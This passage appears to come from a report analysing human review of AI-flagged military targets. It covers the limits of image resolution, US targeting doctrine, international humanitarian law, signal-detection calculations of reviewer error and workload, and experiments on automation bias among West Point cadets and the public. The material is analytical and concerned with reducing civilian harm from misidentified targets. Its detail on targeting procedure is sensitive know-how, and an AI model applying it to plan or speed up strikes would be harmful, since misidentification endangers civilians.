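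The resolution needed to identify a target varies greatly even within one category. In a study of 16 fighter and attack aircraft, observers could identify some when a cycle covered 16 feet on the ground, but they needed a cycle of 2 feet to identify 14 of the 16. Zooming in makes the pixels larger without adding the missing detail. Enhancing contrast may not help either. Researchers in 2008 tried several methods and found no significant rise in recognition, possibly because the important features were still unresolved.

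### Where the Johnson criteria fail

Johnson's values are averages for groups of observers, and they assume adequate contrast and a signal that stands out from the noise. Sjaardema and colleagues report that observers in a 1983 experiment needed 0.5 cycles to notice a target in a plain scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. Another researcher found that correct identification of an aircraft varied by as much as 60 percent with the viewing angle. None of the models reliably predicts performance in every kind of bad weather, and they largely ignore differences between observers.

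Leachtenauer reanalysed two studies of the same 12 armoured vehicles and found that observers' scores varied by 25 percentage points, for example from 40 to 65 percent correct. On average, observers needed 7.5 cycles to identify half the vehicles in ordinary images, and 8.9 and 11.5 cycles in the two sets of infrared images. They needed 18 cycles for the T-55, a Soviet tank, in ordinary images, but still did well on the American M113 personnel carrier at 6.7 cycles. They often confused vehicles that looked alike, but almost never confused some other pairs.

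All 12 vehicles in these studies were military, so the studies can measure how often a trained observer mistakes one tank for another, but not how often an analyst would mistake a farm vehicle for a launcher. For label review, this gap matters more than the exact number of cycles, because the most harmful false alarms are those that flag civilian objects.

The US Army's night-vision laboratory has since developed a replacement, the Targeting Task Performance metric, which takes better account of contrast. It counts cycles on a different scale. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* gives a ratio of 1 to 2.7 between Johnson's cycles and the new ones for recognition and identification, so a threshold from one system does not apply to a cycle count from the other. The new metric is more precise, but it needs experiments for each combination of sensor,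 scene and target. A force that has just moved into new terrain is unlikely to have those results.

### Ownership, use, time and civilians

A reviewer who correctly identifies a vehicle's model may still not know whose it is, because opposing sides can use the same equipment. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use T-72 tanks. Where the two sides have different equipment, the model is evidence of ownership, but reviewers can misidentify it. The American M109 howitzer and the Soviet 2S3 were among the pairs that Leachtenauer's observers confused most often, and that error could lead a reviewer to mistake a friendly gun for an enemy one. Maven's blue outlines around friendly forces help to prevent this, provided that the position data is complete and recent. A vehicle without an outline may belong to the enemy, a civilian, or an ally whose position nobody entered.

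The question of use matters most for objects that both soldiers and civilians use, and barely arises for a missile launcher, which is military by nature. An image can show men carrying boxes into a house, but not whether the boxes hold rockets or food. Hours of drone video show more about who comes and goes, but also give analysts more to misread. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law, warns that people who don't know the weaknesses of intelligence analysis may give vague or incorrect findings too much weight. They may then be too confident about what they have identified and how many civilians are at risk. The strikes at Barisha in Syria and Minab in Iran raised questions about what the attackers knew beyond what the images showed.

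An analyst can also read an image correctly and still be wrong about the present, because the target may have changed since the image was taken. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be 30 kilometres away half an hour after a satellite photographs it. Buildings do not move, but a barracks can become a clinic without any change to its roof.

A clear image may show people without showing whether they are civilians. A man beside the truck could be a soldier out of uniform or the owner of the farm. The presence of civilians also doesn't always make an attack unlawful, because the law weighs the expected harm to them against the military advantage. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* separates two causes of civilian deaths that people easily confuse. In some attacks, the commander has correctly identified a military target and accepted some harm to civilians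 as not excessive. In others, somebody has misidentified the target. Better label review can reduce deaths from misidentification but has little effect on deaths in attacks where the target was correctly identified.

### Vetting, validation and positive identification

US joint doctrine assigns these claims to different people at different stages. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) set out the procedure in *Joint Targeting*. Newer doctrine has replaced that edition, so details may have changed.

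The Joint Chiefs define positive identification as an identification that comes from observing and analysing a target's characteristics. It can be based on visual recognition, electronic signals, systems that distinguish friend from foe, or other physical measurements. The definition sets no minimum number of sources or level of certainty, so a clear image can be enough. They also use "combat identification" for a characterisation of an object accurate enough to support a decision to attack. The staff must have this characterisation before the attack and keep checking for changes during the attack.

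In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the file describes the target's function correctly. This step comes closest to a second opinion on the label, but it is optional. The Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that the commander thinks are at high risk of being mischaracterised or may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting everything would overload the agencies. The agencies' findings don't limit the commander's authority to attack. Vetting selectively is a sensible use of scarce experts if the commander can tell which targets are doubtful. But an irrigation pipe won't look doubtful if the model has labelled it a launcher with a score of 0.95 and an analyst has approved the label.

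According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, an older manual says a target folder should not go to vetting unless it includes basic considerations of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property) and a statement of what intelligence the force would gain or lose by attacking. This rule makes someone consider civilian harm early on, but it doesn't require anyone to recheck whether the target was identified correctly.

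For planned attacks, a board or similar body validates targets and puts those that pass on a list. For targets that come up at short notice, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Positive identification results from the "fix" step, and the "target" step begins with validation of the already identified target. Validators can question the identification, but their task is to judge whether an attack on, say, a launcher would be permitted. That judgment may be correct even if the object was misidentified and there is no launcher.

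The procedure has safeguards against old information. If the force loses track of a moving target, it will probably have to repeat the "fix" step and may have to search for the target again. If much time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should have a chance to raise their concerns again. But the steps may run in parallel, and an aircraft that both finds and attacks a target may go through a much shorter approval process.

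At the "find" step, the staff can also classify an object as "unknown" and keep looking. If the object turns out not to be a target, they discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. "Unknown" is often the right classification for a vehicle that measures 40 by 10 pixels in the image. If the screen only lets analysts accept or reject, an analyst who can't tell has to give an answer the image doesn't support.

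### The legal duty to verify

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the objective is military. They must also check that it has no special protection, as a hospital does, and that the protocol does not otherwise prohibit the attack. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and its doctrine makes compliance with the law of war part of validation.

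Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A correct label can establish an object's nature but gives little evidence of its use or purpose, and the circumstances may change after the analyst has reviewed the image. If there is doubt whether a house or school is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. An "unknown" from the analyst is therefore a reason not to attack such a building, even if the detector has flagged it repeatedly.

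Many states understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a staff with two days and a drone overhead has to do more than a battery under fire. Article 57 doesn't set a percentage of certainty or a number of sources, and it doesn't require anybody to look at the original image. But verification has to add something to the original claim. Suppose an analyst accepts the label "missile launcher", an intelligence summary repeats it, and the target file cites the summary. The file now seems to contain three pieces of evidence, but all of them come from one analyst's look at one flagged object. An intercepted radio message from the launcher's crew would be separate evidence, and so would a radar image that another analyst had examined without seeing the label.

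Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. An analyst who approves a flagged target and then notices that it is an irrigation pipe needs a quick way to reach the people who can stop the strike. Reversing the label in the software is not enough if the firing unit already has its order.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* still described this as the standard in March 2026. The directive does not ban weapons that identify and attack targets without human involvement, but senior officials must review them. The Brennan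 Center thinks these officials could decide that a weapon meets the standard if people make the broader decisions about where and how to use it.

The directive gives an image analyst very little guidance. It covers weapon systems, but Maven only recommends targets and a person gives the order, so the review by senior officials probably doesn't apply to most of what Maven does. Even for weapons, the word "appropriate" is as vague as "in the loop" because it sets no minimum time per image and no acceptable error rate.

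The directive also requires testing and training, which may matter more to reviewers than the wording about judgement. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing and ended most of its work on protecting civilians. With fewer people to find out what the struck objects were, the Pentagon will have more trouble learning how often its reviewers are wrong.

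### Does decision-support software change the duty?

Some legal scholars argue that software such as Maven weakens compliance with humanitarian law even though a person makes the final decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo among those who warn that badly integrated systems can turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of a machine's output. It also cites Netta Goussac and Magdalena Pacholska, who fear that this could erode human judgement in targeting and undermine compliance. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that such systems should support human judgement in these decisions, not replace it.

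Military lawyers who see no new problem argue that Article 57 places the duty on people, whatever tools they use. They add that commanders have always depended on reports they couldn't check themselves, and that a tired observer with binoculars also makes mistakes. In their view, software may improve verification if it combines more sources and leaves more time to study them. Kahn and colleagues take the related view that critics often blame software for human error, and they treat automation bias mainly as a matter of human factors and training.

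The military lawyers seem to be right about the text of the law, since nothing in Article 57 makes the duty lighter or heavier when a detector proposes the target. But what is feasible can change. If an analyst can call up a second sensor in ten seconds, a strike made without doing so is hard to defend. Time pressure is harder to judge because either the commander or the enemy can create it. A commander who demands 500 approvals a day can't use the resulting lack of time as an excuse, but a launcher that may fire within minutes does limit the time for review.

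The disagreement is therefore largely about how people use the software. If analysts look for evidence of their own and reject wrong labels, the law is no harder to comply with than before. If they mostly accept the software's labels, the staff will record targets as verified after little actual checking. Kahn and colleagues say their view does not cover procedures that instruct operators to carry out recommendations without thinking critically. A quota that allows ten seconds per label comes close to such an instruction, though few armies would write one down.

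## What review can achieve in theory: error rates, rarity and workload

How many wrong labels get past review depends on the detector, the reviewer, how rare real targets are and how much time there is for each check. Anyone who knew all four could calculate the number, usually with signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence that dates from the 1940s. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to spot an AI system's mistakes.

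### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer forms an impression of how much the vehicle in a box resembles a launcher. Real launchers look more convincing on average, but blur, shadow and camouflage make some of them look less convincing than some irrigation trucks. The reviewer accepts the box if the resemblance seems strong enough. The cut-off is called the criterion, and it works like a detector's threshold.

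Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell the two groups apart, wherever the cut-off lies:

d′ = z(share of real launchers accepted) − z(share of false boxes accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 percent gives 0, 90 percent gives 1.28 and 10 percent gives −1.28. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the false boxes therefore has a d′ of 2.56, and one who decides every box by coin toss has a d′ of 0.

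Reviewers can choose how much evidence to require before confirming a target (their criterion), but they need a better image, more time or more training to get better at telling real targets from false ones (their sensitivity). An order to "be more careful" may only make them stricter, so that they reject more real launchers along with more false detections.

### Ten thousand vehicles

Suppose a region has 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector with a recall of 90 percent flags 90 of the launchers and misses 10. If its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, it also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Analysts therefore receive 585 boxes, of which 90 contain a launcher, a precision of about 15 percent. Precision is low because other vehicles outnumber launchers 99 to 1, even though the detector correctly leaves 95 percent of them unflagged.

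A skilled reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the real launchers and 10 percent of the false boxes approves 81 launchers and about 50 other vehicles, which raises precision to 62 percent. A weaker reviewer who accepts the same share of launchers but 40 percent of the false boxes approves 81 launchers and 198 other vehicles. Precision is then 29 percent, so about seven in ten accepted labels are wrong even though a person has checked them all.

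Both reviewers also discard 9 real launchers and never see the 10 that the detector missed, so the procedure finds 81 of the 100. Even a perfect reviewer could find no more than 90, because reviewers see only the boxes that the detector draws.

Odds show why the results differ so much. Before anyone looks, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. A detection multiplies the odds by 18, because the detector flags 90 percent of launchers but only 5 percent of other vehicles. The sharp reviewer's acceptance multiplies them by another 9 (90 percent against 10), and the weaker reviewer's by only 2.25. The starting odds matter as much as either factor, as this table shows for the same detector and the same two reviewers:

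| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Real and false boxes | Precision before review | After the sharp reviewer | After the weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 and 450 | 67% | 95% | 82% |
| 100 | 90 and 495 | 15% | 62% | 29% |
| 10 | 9 and 500 | 2% | 14% | 4% |

A force might test its procedure on images of a crowded depot, as in the top row, and then use it over farmland, as in the bottom row. Six out of seven labels that the sharp reviewer accepts would then be wrong, even though nobody's skill had changed. These figures cover only whether the label is correct, not whether an attack would be lawful.

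### Where to set the criterion

The sharp reviewer's criterion would suit a screen on which half the boxes were real. With 495 false boxes to 90 real ones, it is too lenient if both errors are equally bad. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula for the best criterion, which in simplified form is:

β = (share of false boxes ÷ share of real boxes) × (cost of accepting a false box ÷ cost of rejecting a real one)

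The reviewer should accept a box only if its appearance is at least β times as likely for a real launcher as for something else. If the two errors cost the same, β is 495/90, or 5.5. The next table applies the formula to the 585 boxes and a reviewer with a d′ of 2.56:

| Cost of accepting a false box, relative to rejecting a real one | β | Launchers accepted, of 90 | False boxes accepted, of 495 | Precision |
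|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.55 | 84 | 73 | 54% |
| Equal | 5.5 | 66 | 13 | 84% |
| Ten times | 55 | 35 | 1 | 97% |

The same person, with the same eyesight and the same images, can therefore produce a precision of 54 or 97 percent. Reaching the higher figure means rejecting 55 launchers, some of which may later fire. The commander should decide how to weigh those launchers against the driver of an irrigation truck, but unless somebody gives reviewers a rule, each will apply their own. Meyer and Kuchar also cite many experiments in which people shifted their criterion less than the rarity of the signal and the consequences of errors required, a habit known as "sluggish beta".

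### How far to rely on the detector

Analysts should rely on the detector to some extent. If both errors are equally bad, β should be 99 for an analyst searching the 10,000 vehicles without a detector, but 5.5, or 18 times lower, for one judging a vehicle the detector has flagged. In these terms, automation bias is lowering the criterion by more than the detector's accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is lowering it by less.

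Even a person who weighs an aid's output perfectly may gain little from it. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result for a person who sees a yes-or-no aid's output and also examines the evidence. If both have a d′ of 1, their combined d′ is about 1.3. With an unbiased criterion, that raises accuracy from 69 to 74 percent. Pairing the same person with an aid whose d′ is 0.5 yields only 1.08, and with an aid whose d′ is 2, only 2.06. When the two are this unequal, small errors in how much the person trusts the aid outweigh the possible gain. A person who relies too heavily on a weak aid can do worse than they would without it, and one who distrusts a strong aid can do worse than the aid alone.

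These are upper limits because they assume that the person also examines what the aid did not flag. An analyst who works through a list of boxes does not do this.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply the theory to a weapon that classifies targets and needs a person's authorisation. They measure the person's share in the outcome as the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's classification is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the action. The share is 0 if the action always follows the machine's classification and 1 if the two are unrelated. In their example, where a fifth of the objects are targets, the share falls below 20 percent once the machine's d′ is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero at three times. The model assumes a perfectly rational person,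 who will nearly always agree with the machine if it is much better at telling targets from other objects. In the model, the share is also the same whether the person is "in the loop" or "on the loop", because the same information goes into the decision either way.

The measure captures influence rather than quality. In the example of the 10,000 vehicles, the sharp reviewer's share is 45 percent and the weaker reviewer's is 32 percent. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each box would score 31 percent. A low share is therefore a good warning that review has become a formality, but a high share doesn't show that the reviewer is doing any good.

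### Staff and queues

The number of analysts needed is the number of boxes per hour multiplied by the minutes per check, divided by 60. If the 585 boxes arrive every hour and each takes two minutes, the force needs 585 × 2 / 60, or 19.5 analysts working without breaks. In practice it needs more, because boxes arrive in bursts.

Ten analysts must either cut each check to about a minute or let a queue grow. At two minutes per box, they get through 300 an hour, leaving 285 unchecked. After eight hours, 2,280 boxes are waiting and a new one waits about seven and a half hours for review, by which time a launcher may be far away. The force can also raise the detector's threshold. If the detector's scores follow the usual bell curves, cutting its false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent reduces the load to 172 boxes an hour, which six analysts can handle. But the detector then misses 27 launchers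 instead of 10, a loss that the reviewers' improved workload figures don't show.

How much accuracy a shorter check costs depends on how a person's judgement develops with time. Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010), in *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, studied this mathematically for an operator who judges camera feeds. They assume an S-shaped curve, for example

P = p₀ / (1 + e^−(at − b))

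where P is the chance that the operator recognises something that is there after t seconds, and p₀, a and b depend on the person. The chance stays low at first, rises steeply and then levels off. With invented values of p₀ = 0.95, a = 0.2 and b = 4, it is 11 percent after 10 seconds and 76 percent after 27. Suppose 60 launchers are waiting and the reviewer has ten minutes. At 10 seconds each, the reviewer recognises about 7 of them. By spending 27 seconds on each of 22 and skipping the rest, the reviewer recognises about 17.

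Srivastava and colleagues prove that the best policy under load can be to drop some tasks entirely. The result is incomplete for target review because, in their model, a wrong answer carries no penalty and nothing happens to a dropped task. In a targeting cell, the other 38 boxes need their own status, such as "not reviewed", or somebody later in the chain may assume they were accepted or rejected.

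Reviewers can't be relied on to judge how much time they need. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017), which deals with searches of imagery from unmanned vehicles, observes that people have an imperfect sense of this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists insufficient presentation time among the reasons overseers miss warning signs.

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulates a cyber defence system that acts automatically on alerts nobody has time to check. When analysts review all alerts instead of 12 percent of them, the chance of acting on a harmless event falls from 12.6 to 0.7 percent. The chance of stopping an attack also falls, from 97.1 to 88.5 percent, because the analysts wrongly dismiss one real attack in ten. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full review is not the best way to detect attacks, which is true on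 their assumptions. But only 2 percent of the simulated events are attacks, so full review raises the share of actions aimed at real attacks from about 14 to 72 percent. If the action were a missile strike instead of a blocked connection, most people would consider that worth the missed detections. The rates are illustrative, so the simulation shows how the trade-off works but not how large it would be in any real organisation.

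### When both checks fail together

The calculation for the 10,000 vehicles multiplied the detector's factor of 18 by the reviewer's factor of 9. If the factor of 9 comes from a test on ordinary vehicles, multiplying is valid only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's, meaning that the vehicles the detector misclassified are no harder for the reviewer than the rest.

Suppose a test on a random mix of vehicles has shown that the reviewer mistakes 10 percent of non-launchers for launchers, or 990 of the 9,900. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's, about 50 of the detector's 495 false boxes are among those 990, and precision after review is 62 percent. If everything that fools the detector also fools the reviewer, all 495 are among them. The reviewer then removes 9 real launchers and no false boxes, so precision falls from 15 percent to 14, even though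 the reviewer did well in the test.

The truth probably lies between these extremes, but there are reasons to expect a good deal of overlap between the detector's errors and the reviewer's. The detector sends the reviewer the vehicles that most resemble the launchers in its training images, which people labelled by eye. If a pipe on a flatbed covers the same 40 by 10 pixels as a launcher would, the image contains nothing else that either the detector or the reviewer could use to tell them apart. When shown such look-alikes, the sharp reviewer may well perform like the weaker one and accept 40 percent of false boxes.

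The same condition applies to a second analyst. If a colleague with the sharp reviewer's rates independently checks the 131 accepted boxes, 73 launchers and 5 other vehicles remain, and precision reaches 94 percent. A colleague misled by the same blur and shadow removes far fewer of the false boxes. Because both analysts must accept a box, each extra check can also lose more real launchers. With the independent check, the total lost rises from 19 to 27.

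### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared evidence can also make people too confident. If an analyst thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the truck is a launcher, and the detector's calibrated score gives the same odds, combining the two as independent evidence gives 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If both judgements rest on the same outline in the same image, the correct odds are still 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect.

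Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when this makes a person with an AI less accurate than one of them alone. They describe evidence as a set of cues, which for the truck might be its outline, its shadow and the tracks behind it. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The capability τ measures how informative somebody's cues are in total, and gives an accuracy of Φ(√(τ/2)) when working alone, where Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. Trust, β̂, is the weight that the person puts on the AI's evidence, with 1 meaning face value. For someone who ignores the overlap completely, and if half of all cases are real, the conditions are:

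- The pair does worse than the person alone if λ > 1 − β̂/2 and τ(AI) < τ(person) × (β̂ + 2λ − 2) / β̂.
- The pair does worse than the AI alone if τ(AI) > τ(person) × [2β̂ − 1 + √((2β̂ − 1)² + 8β̂λ)] / (4β̂λ), for any λ above 0.

If an analyst is right 80 percent of the time, takes the detector's output at face value and shares 90 percent of its cues, the two together are more accurate than either alone only when the detector's own accuracy is between about 77 and 81 percent. Below that range the analyst would do better alone, and above it the detector would.

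With those values, however, double-counting lowers the analyst's accuracy by at most about one percentage point compared with working alone, or about three points if the analyst gives the detector twice its proper weight. The larger problem is that a second look provides less protection than people expect. Two judges who are each right 80 percent of the time reach 88 percent together if their evidence is independent, but only 81 percent if they share nine-tenths of it. A radar image or an hour of earlier footage is therefore more valuable than a second opinion on the same picture.

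A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than either party alone, so in the model any worse result comes from how people combine the evidence. Kong and colleagues also show that, for someone who ignores the overlap, the range of conditions under which one party alone does better only widens when real cases make up more or less than half of the total. This is a problem for target review, where real targets are rare. But their main measure is the share of correct answers, which works poorly for rare targets because a reviewer who rejected all 585 boxes would miss every real target and still be right 85 percent of the time.

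The test of the model used data from an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a language model's help. The workers gave the AI's answers about a quarter of the weight they should have, and the data ruled out that they ignored the overlap completely. Their accuracy still rose from 61 to 82 percent. The estimated overlap was 7 percent for one AI and 13 percent for the other, far below the level at which the model predicts that AI help makes a person less accurate, so the experiment didn't test that prediction. The overlap is probably much larger when an analyst and a detector share one image, but nobody has estimated by how much.

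### The missing numbers

Every result above depends on quantities that a force has to measure: how many launchers are in the area, how many the detector finds, how many false boxes it produces, what share of the detected launchers and false boxes the reviewer accepts, and how much the detector's and reviewer's evidence overlaps. The theory can show which measurement matters most. If the sharp reviewer accepted 70 percent of the launchers instead of 90, precision would fall from 62 percent to 56. If the reviewer accepted 40 percent of the false boxes instead of 10, precision would fall to 29 percent. A force that wants to know how far it can trust accepted labels should therefore first measure how often its reviewers accept false boxes.

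The log of clicks does not show the precision of the accepted boxes. The sharp reviewer accepts 131 of the 585 boxes, or 22 percent. Someone who accepted 131 boxes at random would leave the same total in the log, but with a precision of 15 percent. An experimenter who knows what every vehicle is can tell these two reviewers apart in an afternoon, but a headquarters at war often can't do so at all.

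## Experiments on identifying targets with an automated aid

In experiments with images whose contents were known, researchers have counted the errors that cadets, soldiers, air force analysts and members of the public made with an automated aid. The aids ranged from a line of advice to boxes drawn by a real detector. Some participants relied on the aid too much and others too little. Much of the difference probably comes from how good the aid was and whether people formed their own opinion before seeing its answer.

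### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment with cadets from a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's academy. The course director invited 529 cadets by email, and 236 completed the experiment, which took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a bonus of 0.1 percent of the course points. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university and taken part in a 2022 survey of the public in nine countries.

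Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. They had a guide for comparing the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned each time whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. In most rounds, after their first answer, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing and training. They could then keep or change their answer. In about one in nine rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood.

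The advice was fictitious. Kahn and colleagues made it right or wrong at random, so it was right about half the time regardless of what participants had read about testing.

Cadets changed their answers less often than the public did, and what they had read made a difference. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it had not. The public's two figures were almost the same, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Neither group responded very differently to an AI and a human analyst. (A summary table in the same paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, without explaining the difference.)

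To count errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the five easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice, where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

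### What the percentages count

The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. Their denominators, 516 and 1,592, are close to the number of easy rounds in which participants received any AI advice, right or wrong. The advice was right in about half of these rounds, where participants could not make this error. Dividing the cadets' 20 errors by half of 516 gives 7.8 percent, and the same calculation for the public gives 18 percent.

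The adjusted rates come from a regression, a statistical method that allows for other differences between the groups, here age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues ran it only on rounds with wrong advice, which is why the rates are about twice as high. These rates are more useful to a force that wants to know what happens when its software is wrong. They are also uncertain, because the cadets made only 20 such errors, and the 95 percent confidence interval for their rate runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

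Even these rates include rounds in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, barely better than chance. If their first answers in the timed rounds were about as accurate, wrong advice changed a right answer to a wrong one roughly one time in ten among the cadets and one time in three among the public.

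The 45 percent for rejecting correct advice is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then learned that the AI agreed had no reason to change the answer, but seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice. The paper describes a filter that would have removed such rounds, but the totals are inconsistent with its use. The cadets received correct AI advice in about 258 easy rounds, and 229 of those were counted as algorithm aversion. If the cadets' first answer was right in 77 percent of those 258 rounds, they could have actually rejected the advice in only about 60. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. It therefore only weakly supports their finding that both groups reject correct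 advice far more often than they accept wrong advice.

On these two measures, someone who ignored every recommendation would score 0 percent for following wrong advice and about 50 percent for rejecting correct advice. The cadets came close to that, at 3.9 and 44.4 percent. Ignoring the advice was a good policy because the advice was right only half the time, although the participants had no way of knowing this. The experiment therefore shows that cadets are harder to sway than young civilians, but it is weaker evidence for the conclusion that they are better calibrated, meaning that their trust more closely matches the AI's accuracy. The cadets did give more weight to an adviser that had supposedly been tested, as a calibrated person should, but that adviser was no more accurate than the other.

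### Why the cadets made fewer errors

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI helped the cadets, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. Their average on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public. But in the regression this index did not predict who followed wrong advice, and neither did the practice score. (The regression looked only for a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a more complicated one.)

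Other differences between the groups could explain the result equally well. The cadets had passed a demanding selection, their course director had sent them the survey, and they could expect to use such systems as officers. They all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The surveys were three years apart, and chatbots came into everyday use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft by its wings doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but people's reaction to the words "AI algorithm" may well have changed since 2022.

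The experiment differs from target review in several ways. Participants did not work for hours or learn from experience how good the adviser was. Every image contained one aircraft, which was already pointed out, so participants could not miss an object that the machine had failed to flag. Kahn and colleagues note that they tested only one of the two forms of automation bias.

The error count also leaves out the five hard rounds, in which one of the three distinguishing features was completely hidden. This was reasonable, because a participant who can't check the advice can't fairly be blamed for following it. But analysts often face the same situation, and the best answer may then be "unknown", which the participants could not choose.

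### Nine countries and the effect of a little knowledge

The survey that supplied the comparison group was much larger. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). They sampled only city dwellers in China and Russia. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, so many of them were close to guessing.

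Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of its advice, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would fall in between. Their results mostly matched this prediction. With other factors held constant, participants with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. Familiarity with AI alone showed a similar pattern, at 19, 29 and 22 percent.

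These figures count all changes of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a person who switches 16 percent of the time may be judging the advice carefully or just be stubborn. A separate analysis of participants who had done poorly in practice is more informative because it counts only changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Among people with little AI background, about half of these changes were improvements, as one would expect from advice that is right half the time. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 percent were improvements, so they seem to have been better at picking out the advice worth taking. The results are least certain at the top of the scale, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

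People who were better at the task also relied less on the AI. Those who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, against 18 percent for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers switched about 20 percent of the time when told the AI had completed its testing and 16 percent when told it had not, while people with low practice scores switched about equally often in both cases. This is a concern for a force that assigns its least experienced analysts to an immature detector, because they may not discount its output much even if warned.

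Participants switched their answers most often on the human analyst's advice when they were told that the adviser's testing and training were complete, but more often on the AI's advice than the analyst's when told that they were not.

The switching rate was three to four percentage points higher in the harder rounds. This suggests that error rates for unclear images would be somewhat higher than those in the easy rounds at West Point.

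### Searching a scene with a detector's boxes

Getting line-by-line advice about one aircraft is very different from reviewing a screen full of boxes. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (Deza, Surana and Eckstein, 2019) describes an experiment closer to the second task. In it, 120 observers looked for armed people in computer-generated outdoor scenes. Each scene contained 20 people, of whom zero to three carried a weapon. The observers reported how many armed people they had seen and then clicked on their positions. They worked for two 20-minute sessions, with instructions to get through as many scenes as they could without becoming careless.

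In some sessions, observers also saw the output of a detector that Deza and colleagues had trained for the task. It drew red boxes around people it classed as armed and blue boxes around those it classed as unarmed, if the score was at least 0.8. It could mistake an unarmed person for an armed one, but all its boxes were on real people, which made it easier to work with than most detectors in the field.

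Deza and colleagues focused on the smallest figures, which were hardest to judge. They split the observers by whether they found a larger or smaller share of the armed people than the detector did. Both groups mistook fewer unarmed people for armed ones when they had the boxes. Average sensitivity (d′) rose from 2.84 to 3.13 among the stronger observers and from 2.42 to 2.62 among the weaker ones, but tests that compared the groups' second sessions found no statistically significant change in sensitivity.

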